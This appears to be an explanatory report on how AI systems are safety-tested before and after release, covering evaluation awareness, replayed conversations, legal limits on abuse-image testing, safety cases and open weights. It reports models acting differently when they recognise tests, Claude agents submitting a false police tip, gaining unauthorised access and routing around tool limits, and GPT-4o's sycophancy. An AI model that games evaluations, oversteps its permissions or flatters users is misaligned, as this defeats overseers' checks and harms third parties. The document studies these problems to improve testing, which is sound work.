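The size of the distortion depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model fails on 2% of risky requests when it treats them as real and on 0.2% when it treats them as a test. If it recognises every test, the measured failure rate will be 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in use. If it recognises a quarter of them, the measured rate will be 1.55%, much closer to the 2% rate in use.

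Researchers often look for signs that a model recognises a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that some alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, at least doubled the rate at which OpenAI models showed awareness of being tested. It also reports that in a separate training run on a larger model, the rate rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

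Models likely recognize tests partly because developers train them on similar cases. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that one set of artificial temptations used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very similar to material from its training. On that set, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training. Training a model to avoid the failures found by a test may therefore also teach it what the test looks like.

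Some safety tests have already been compromised because models recognised them. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often written that it was being tested. The company expected that the model had also recognised tests without writing so. Ivanov reports in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not properly assess the alignment of the later Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was so strongly aware of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests.

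These examples mostly involve elaborate scenarios in which a model might get the chance to deceive its operator or commit a crime. A one-line request for a nude picture of a classmate contains far fewer clues that it is a test. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to distrust tests built on such scenarios than to distrust every test of refusals.

### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. A new model rewrites the last answer in a sample of past chats, a method OpenAI used for its GPT-5.6 forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked whether this method also makes tests harder to recognise.

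They used GPT-5.2 and measured its recognition of tests in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or real use. Automated monitors also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others would oversee or score its behaviour.

| Material | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
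|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The replayed conversations come close to real use on all three measures. The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms on real conversations mostly involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

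When asked, the model could identify nearly all the traditional tests (first column), but it mentioned an alignment test without prompting in about a quarter of the scheming cases and hardly any of the reward-hacking ones (second column). The model may not use its ability to recognise tests unless someone asks, and the second column misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. In the earlier example, the measured failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to about 1.5%, depending on which column is closer to the truth.

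Replaying also gives fairly good forecasts. For OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from actual use, and made retrospective predictions for earlier models. In 13 comparisons where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts did so 7 times. The median error across all the predictions was a factor of 1.5.

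However, a much simpler forecast did about as well for GPT-5.4. Assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model was more accurate than replaying in 9 of the 20 categories, and replaying had no better score on average. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, so there was little change to predict. Replaying was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

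The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

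Replaying past conversations finds only the failures they happen to provoke, so it can't replace adversarial tests. OpenAI does not expect replaying to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Past conversations also can't show how people will use, or attack, an ability that earlier models lacked.

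### Tests that would create illegal material

The direct way to test whether an image generator will make child sexual abuse images is to ask it for one, but if the safety measures fail, the tester has created an illegal image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images from the internet, explained in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers in Britain risked committing an offence even if they created one by accident. Repeating the test with the safety measures switched off helps to interpret a result with no illegal images, but it would be even harder to justify because the tester would expect to create them.

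EU law leaves room for such tests but doesn't authorise them directly. The AI Act's new prohibition on systems that generate child abuse material has an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish certain acts when someone commits them without right. Recital 13 of the EU regulation gives examples of what the exception covers, including police investigations and the legitimate use of an AI system in red teaming and evaluation to assess whether it complies with the prohibition.

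A recital explains a law but does not create a defence that national law lacks. A company with testers in three member states therefore has to check the criminal law of all three. The wording also ties testing to compliance with this prohibition, so it gives less support to a researcher comparing filters out of scientific interest.

The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no such exception to the parallel ban on intimate images of people who have not consented. Testers can often avoid the problem by asking adult volunteers for permission to try to make intimate images of them. The generator receives no information about their consent, so it should treat their photographs like anyone else's. But the law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and an employee whose manager asks may not feel free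 to refuse. Tests on volunteers also can't show how the model handles film stars and politicians, whose faces it may have learned from its training data. Consent can't make it legal to generate child abuse material.

Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a "Technology Testing Defence", under which a minister can permit organisations to possess image generators made to produce child sexual abuse material, for purposes such as testing. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers intend to choose AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

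The defence is broader than the government first proposed. The minister Lord Hanson told a fellow peer in a letter that it could also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming children. This would let an authorised tester check a chatbot's answers as well as an image generator's pictures.

The Act lets ministers create this defence through regulations, but a developer cannot rely on it until ministers have made those regulations and authorised that developer to test. Kingsley Napley gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act takes effect, but its parts start at different times, and the new offence concerning abuse-image generators was still not in force in August.

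Authorised testing will also be expensive. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government plans to have a group of experts oversee it, protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers who may find the work distressing. In a policy paper on the defence, the UK government left open the possibility of making it a crime, punishable by a fine, for authorised testers to seriously break their safety conditions. These precautions are reasonable, but they will probably mean fewer testers and smaller tests. Other researchers will also struggle to check the grading, because the images that show a failure are illegal to share.

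Indirect tests can reduce the amount of illegal material that testers need to create. A provider can disconnect the image generator and send written requests to the input filter alone. If the filter misses 10 of 1,000 forbidden requests, the whole product can fail on at most those 10, or 1%, provided the filter works the same way in the product. It may fail on none of them, since refusal training or an output filter could stop them. An authorised tester would then need to run only those 10 requests on the whole product.

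An output filter is harder to test indirectly because it needs images to check. An organisation that may lawfully hold known abuse images could run the filter on its own premises and tell the provider only how many images it missed. But those images may differ from what a generator would produce, so the filter could do better on them than in use. A provider can also compare its training data with lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which checks the data cleaning but not the finished generator.

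A tester could instead use lawful substitutes, such as requests for nude pictures of fictional adults. If the generator can't produce those, it probably can't produce worse ones. If it can, the test shows little about how well it protects children, because the provider may have trained it to refuse the two kinds of request separately. None of these indirect tests measures the failure rate of the whole product. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* introduces practical steps for developers and companies that host models, which the institute worked on with the child safety organisation Thorn.

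### Tests that reach real websites

Testing an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can affect people who don't know about the test, whereas a chatbot that only writes text to a tester can do little harm during a test.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form as if it were a possible witness and submitted it.

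According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. A list of forbidden actions protects outsiders only from dangers that the testers thought of. Allowing the model only to read pages would have been safer.

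Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Most of the delay came from Anthropic's failure to notice the tip, so faster reporting rules alone would have made little difference. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, which was luck and not a result of the test's design.

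The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

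The company had disclosed four more serious incidents earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Here the danger was that a model might treat real systems as part of a test. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity measures, as is normal when testers want to know what a model can do, and a mistake can do the most harm in such runs.

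Finding such incidents afterwards is difficult because developers run so many tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search for break-ins might not flag a false statement typed into a public form.

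Monitoring during the test can prevent harm instead of finding it months later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier sometimes fails, and its false alarms may end some harmless tests early.

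Anthropic has also given up some testing for the sake of safety. After the July disclosures, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that in October the company suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. The suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Until then, its internal evaluations can't show how Claude handles live websites, with their broken links, sudden changes and misleading instructions.

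Simulation can recover some of that realism. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools. When the tested model tried to open a file or contact a server, the second model wrote a plausible response. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, then had another model compare each simulated continuation with the real one and pick which was real. It picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

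That is an impressive improvement, but the tested model might still be able to tell the difference even if a judge can't. The original session also becomes less helpful when the new model does something its predecessor did not, and new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to appear in those cases. For the false police tip, a copy of the web page with a form that sent nothing would have been enough to record the model's decision to submit it.

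### Private conversations

Testers can avoid artificial prompts by replaying real conversations, but people wrote those conversations for their own purposes and may have described an illness, a marriage or a plan for suicide. Providers can ask for consent, publish only totals, or replace the conversations with invented ones, but each choice leaves testers with less useful information.

In a study by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The study also excluded temporary chats and traffic from business customers and the API. People who refuse consent may use the product differently, and someone who wants to discuss suicide may well choose a temporary chat. Suppose excluded conversations make up 30% of the total, and safety measures fail in 3 of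 every 10,000 of them but in only 1 of every 10,000 others. The failure rate in the sample would be 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1.6, and analysing more of the included conversations would not correct the error.

Sharing a conversation also carries privacy risks, even when the user has consented. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifiable information before its tests, but a long account of a rare disease and a dispute at work might identify someone without naming them. Deleting more detail protects people better, but it can also remove the hint that a chatbot should have noticed.

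Aggregation means publishing totals or rates without the conversations behind them, as OpenAI did. This protects users and still lets readers compare models, but outsiders can't reread the alleged failures to find the grader's mistakes. Even an accurate rate doesn't show whether the failures share a cause. Aggregation may also fail to protect people in very small groups, since a report of one failure among three users in a particular town might identify the person concerned. Leaving out such groups protects those people but may hide a severe failure.

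In synthetic reconstruction, a person or a model writes a new conversation with the same topic, length, language and mood as a real one, but without the user's words. A provider can give these conversations to outside testers and produce more of them for rare situations. But a reconstruction keeps only the features its writer noticed. If teenagers refer to self-harm with a slang term that the writer takes for a joke, the reconstructions will probably leave it out, and a filter that misses the term will pass the test. Invented conversations may also bring back the artificial signs that help a model recognise a test.

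Article 4a of the amended EU AI Act lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI systems, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it afterwards, and record why they needed it. The article gives no general permission to use such data for safety tests. Even for work on bias, the ban on sharing means that a company couldn't simply hand the data to an outside auditor.

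Outsiders can use conversations that people agreed to make public. WildChat contains anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users allowed researchers to publish in return for free access. Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the results were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

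That is useful for an outsider who would otherwise have no forecast. But the conversations are old, and people who know that strangers will read their messages may leave out the most sensitive matters. Outside testers also usually can't see a model's full chain of thought. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. With errors this large, an auditor could notice a tenfold difference between two products but could not confirm a provider's claim to have halved its failure rate.

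## What a test before release can establish

Passing a test justifies releasing a product only if the tested version is the one released, the test conditions match use, the sample is large enough, the threshold is right, and conditions do not change afterwards. If each of these five premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 59%.

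### The five premises

Providers often test a version that is only close to the final one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that all the evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training). According to The Decoder, a former OpenAI employee called testing on checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers doing most outside testing on earlier "proxy" models, but leaves open how similar they need to be to the final model. Test results can be applied to the released model if the provider reruns at least a fixed part of the tests on that exact version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the logs of live systems record the versions of the model,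 prompt, tool software and policy. If the test report included the same details, a reader could check that the tested and live versions match.

The second premise, that test conditions match use, is often false for standard tests. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the harmful prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the prompts differ from ordinary use, but not whether they differ from real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can also differ by about 5–20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. To support the premise, a provider has to test the whole product on requests sampled from use, and list the kinds of use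 that the sample doesn't cover.

The provider should first choose the failure rate it needs to rule out, because the sample size it needs depends on that rate. For very rare failures, no practical sample is large enough. Kaur calculates that when a failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure can't halve the odds that a product has that rate rather than half that rate. The provider then needs other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

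The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and Kaur shows how to derive it. Suppose that releasing an unsafe product is L times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release is then worthwhile only if the odds that the product is unsafe are below 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, the test result must multiply them by 1/(L × O) or less. With L = 100 and even odds at the start, that factor is 1/100. If an unsafe product fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, the provider needs 915 independent results without a failure to reach that factor. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs 92,097.

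A provider that chooses the threshold L has a reason to make it lenient, because it earns money from releasing. It could also wait to choose L until it has seen the results. Publishing L and the reasons for it before the test prevents the provider from fitting L to the results, and lets outsiders argue about whether L is too lenient.

The last premise, that conditions will not change, is false for almost every product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense has got round some models' refusals. A provider can't stop conditions from changing, but it can limit the approval to a named version and set of conditions, and state which changes end the approval. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing again after changes such as new tools, further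 training for a special field, or a newly discovered way round the safety measures.

Drawing a conclusion from a failed test takes fewer assumptions than drawing one from a passed test. One confirmed harmful answer shows that the tested version can produce it, even if the sample was small or unrepresentative.

### From development tests to outside testers

Google's published scheme for generative AI has four types of test. One is the development evaluation, which the model's developers run during training to compare the model with the launch criteria and to see what each safety measure contributes. They use the results to correct the model, so the scores gradually become less informative. If a model fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and the developers train it on those 20, it may pass all 1,000 the next time and still fail 2% of new ones.

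Assurance evaluations are meant to avoid this. A separate group runs them at the end of major stages of development, and Google strictly controls the test data. The developers receive only general findings. They might learn that the model is weak on harassment, for example, but not which prompts it failed, so they have to correct the weakness more broadly.

Specialist teams then attack the model in a less structured way, looking for faults that nobody has written a test for. Finally, outside experts design and run their own tests.

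Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes the first three types for an image generator. Development tests covered violence, hate and sexual content, and Imagen 4 did as well as or better than Imagen 3. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't establish that either model is safe enough. Specialised teams separately tested content safety, including child safety. Google ran these tests on the model and expected further testing as it built Imagen 4 into products.

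Outside testers are independent but often have little time. The UK AI Security Institute describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks, and full expert attacks can take several weeks more. The institute prepares and reviews its experiments in advance so that it can start as soon as it gets access. It also asks for a version of the model without refusals, the ability to switch safety measures on and off, and the company's own results. Even so, it considers the science too young for its tests to certify that a system is safe.

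The public may see little of this testing. In April 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through development and assurance evaluations before release. A week later Google had still not published a model card, so readers knew tests had taken place but could not judge the results.

If the red team finds a fault in the last week before release and the developers retrain the model, the earlier assurance results apply only to the previous version. The provider needs time to test the retrained model. Otherwise, the first premise, that the version tested is the version released, no longer holds.

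### Limited rollout

In a limited rollout, a provider gives the product to a small group before everyone else. Software engineers call a gradual version of this a canary release. The provider might start with 1% of users, then move to 5% and 25%, and return to the old version if an alarm goes off. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests automatic criteria for expanding or reversing a release, such as leaks of private data or an unusual pattern of tool use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing AI agents, matched to the agents' autonomy and the sensitivity of their work.

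A rollout exposes a system to real users, who do things that testers didn't think of. In 2025, Anthropic piloted Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in a web browser. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company justified the pilot by arguing that internal tests can't reproduce the range of requests, websites and malicious content that people encounter, and planned to use it to improve its filters against prompt injection.

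A company's own staff can also be the first users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Pilot users may differ from later users. Employees know how to report a fault, and volunteers tend to be enthusiasts. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that Anthropic also urged people to avoid using Claude for Chrome on financial, medical or legal sites. This advice protected users, but it meant the pilot could reveal little about the sites where a mistake would do the most harm.

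A rollout also creates risks for people who never agreed to take part. A pilot user can consent to the risk that an agent will send a foolish email, but the recipient can't. When an image generator fails, the person harmed may be a user's classmate who has never heard of the tool.

A rollout has to be large to reveal rare harms. If a fault causes serious harm once in 100,000 conversations, a rollout of a million conversations would include about ten cases, each involving someone the provider was trying to protect. A rollout limited to a small share of users can still reach many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a rollout to 1% of them would have reached 5 million.

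### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. Even so, the released model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

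The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experts also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions and habits with those of other users.

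The automated results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some experts, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these vague warnings, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, already had an entire section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

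A bigger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI, because it would only have measured users' preferences more precisely. People often like to hear that they are right, so the model's excessive agreement could itself raise the score.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the harm quickly. The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours, but it couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

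OpenAI then changed its release rules:

- Problems with hallucination (invented facts), deception, reliability or personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is a person's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy became part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Informal testing by experts will count for more in the final decision.
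- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first rule is the most important but will be hard to apply. OpenAI hasn't published how often its experts feel that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, blocking each one would be impractical. OpenAI could instead respond to a vague warning with a short investigation. It would ask the experts for the conversations that bothered them, work out what these have in common, and write a test for it. In this case, a test made up of a few dozen conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea might have been enough.

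### A safety case with a time limit

The AI Security Institute's example safety case deals with the fifth premise directly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk from the hours skilled testers need to defeat an AI assistant's safety measures.

In their model, the yearly risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

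where a is the number of attempts per year to cause large-scale harm, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers persist, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with it. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

The calculation counts safety measures as a delay to the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting those answers past the safety measures adds 30 days, the project takes 50 days.

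In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, and a finished project has a 10% chance of success. Without safety measures a project takes 20 days, and 60% of attackers would persist that long. With them it takes 50 days, and only 15% would persist. The expected number of successes is therefore 0.6 a year without safety measures and 0.15 with them. If there would be 0.05 a year without any assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.10, and a developer with a threshold of 0.20 could release it. If someone then publishes a faster jailbreak that cuts the project to 35 days, and 35% of attackers persist that long, the added risk rises to 0.30. That is above the threshold, so the original test no longer justifies keeping the assistant available.

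The developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release, with testers who also look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, it strengthens the safety measures or restricts access within a month. These policies replace the assumption that conditions will not change with a weaker one, that the developer will notice a change and respond in time.

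Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily but checked it with a simulation in which every safety measure suddenly stops working. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The delay would be much shorter for a harm that someone can cause in an afternoon, a problem the researchers leave open.

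They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and very cautious inputs could make it raise constant false alarms. The argument relies partly on language models being unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That assumption has weakened since 2025 because newer models recognise many tests. The risk figure is therefore less useful than the list of assumptions the release depends on, with a plan for what to do when one fails.

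### Small updates

Many providers release updates too often to rerun every test after each minor change. But the GPT-4o case shows that testing each change separately is not enough, and OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, as well as in larger combinations, so the provider has to test the finished version with all of them in place.

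A regression test on the updated version is a sensible minimum, but it detects only known faults that have returned. The provider can add tests for whatever the update might affect. For instance, a new reward based on users' approval calls for a test of whether the model flatters users. Changes to training rewards, memory or tools justify running most of the full sequence of tests, because they can alter behaviour in every kind of conversation.

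Comparing two versions also takes more data than checking one. Kaur calculates that 299 results without a failure make a failure rate of 1% unlikely, but that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 0.5%. A small regression test could therefore miss a doubling of the failure rate after an update.

### Relying on a supplier's tests

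A supplier's safety tests on a model may not apply to a counselling application that another company builds on it. The supplier tested the model with its own instructions and filters, and probably not with the other company's documents or with distressed users.

The supplier's bad test results are more likely than its good ones to hold for an application built on the model. If the model handles long conversations about suicide badly, the application probably will too, unless the company adds something to prevent it. But the company's own instructions could make the application handle these conversations badly even if the model handles them well.

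The company should ask the supplier which version it tested, which safety measures were switched on, and whether it will announce changes. The company should then test its own application, as Google advises developers to do. A small company can't repeat the supplier's tests, but it can focus a few hundred test cases on what it has added and on the people it serves. If the supplier offers a fixed version of the model, using that version keeps the test results valid for longer.

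### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw those copies. The example safety case doesn't work for gpt-oss-120b, since it assumes that the developer can keep the safety measures in place and restrict access within a month.

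The test before release therefore has to cover modified versions of the model that other people may make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" level of risk in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

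That is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But comparison with other open models is a weak threshold, because it rises with every release. Ten developers could each add a small risk that together would amount to a large one. Attackers will also have years to improve on the methods OpenAI tried.

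The UK AI Security Institute reports joint research in which cleaning the training data was over ten times more effective at resisting harmful retraining than defences added later. But Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of retraining steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. A model that never learned a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if someone gives it a textbook.

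Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, left material about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Leaving out the material therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. These figures don't show how quickly someone could restore the lost ability by retraining.

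Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a provider can delay it by offering the model as a hosted service first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days of hosted use can reveal accidental failures and common jailbreaks while the provider can still postpone publication, but not what people will do once they can alter the weights. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders also had no way to check the company's figures before the weights came out. Casper and colleagues discuss an intermediate step, in which customers retrain the model through the provider's own service. The provider can then see how customers try to change the model and can still decide to withhold the weights.

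## Testing again during deployment

After release, a provider can check its safety measures by repeated testing or by monitoring. In repeated testing, the provider sends chosen requests to the live product and compares the responses with answers known to be right. In monitoring, it examines whatever users send and how the product responds.

### Chosen requests and real traffic

Suppose an update breaks an image generator's filter for requests in Portuguese. A regression test that includes a hundred Portuguese requests will reveal the fault the next time the provider runs it. Monitoring will reveal the fault only after people have received forbidden pictures and someone has reviewed them.

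Monitoring works better than repeating a fixed set of test requests when users' behavior changes. If pupils adopt a new slang word for nude pictures, the fixed set won't contain it, so the filter will keep passing the test while real requests get through. A reviewer reading a sample of real requests might notice the word within days.

Monitoring also misses some failures. A weakness that nobody has used yet leaves no trace in the traffic. Some customers don't let the provider read their conversations, and watermarks usually disappear on other platforms. Providers also tend to search their traffic with classifiers much like the filters they are checking. Filters often miss the same requests, so this search can overlook the failures it is meant to find.

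Monitoring figures can be hard to interpret without a repeated test. If a filter blocked 400 requests a day in May and 200 a day in June, fewer people may be asking for forbidden images, or the filter may be missing half of the requests it used to block. The provider can check by rerunning 1,000 forbidden requests from May. If the filter still blocks about as many of them as before, users' behaviour has probably changed, though they may be using wording that the filter doesn't recognise rather than making fewer forbidden requests.

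The EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, considers information about how people use a model and how it behaves a complement to evaluations before release, and useful at several stages of assessing systemic risk. The Office discussed this on 17 July 2026 with signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the code on marking AI-generated content. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the Office explained how analysing a model's use can form part of post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 of the code for general-purpose models. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives a similar account.

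### What should trigger a new test

An earlier test result stops being reliable when something it depended on changes. A provider can list those changes in advance and decide which tests to run after each one.

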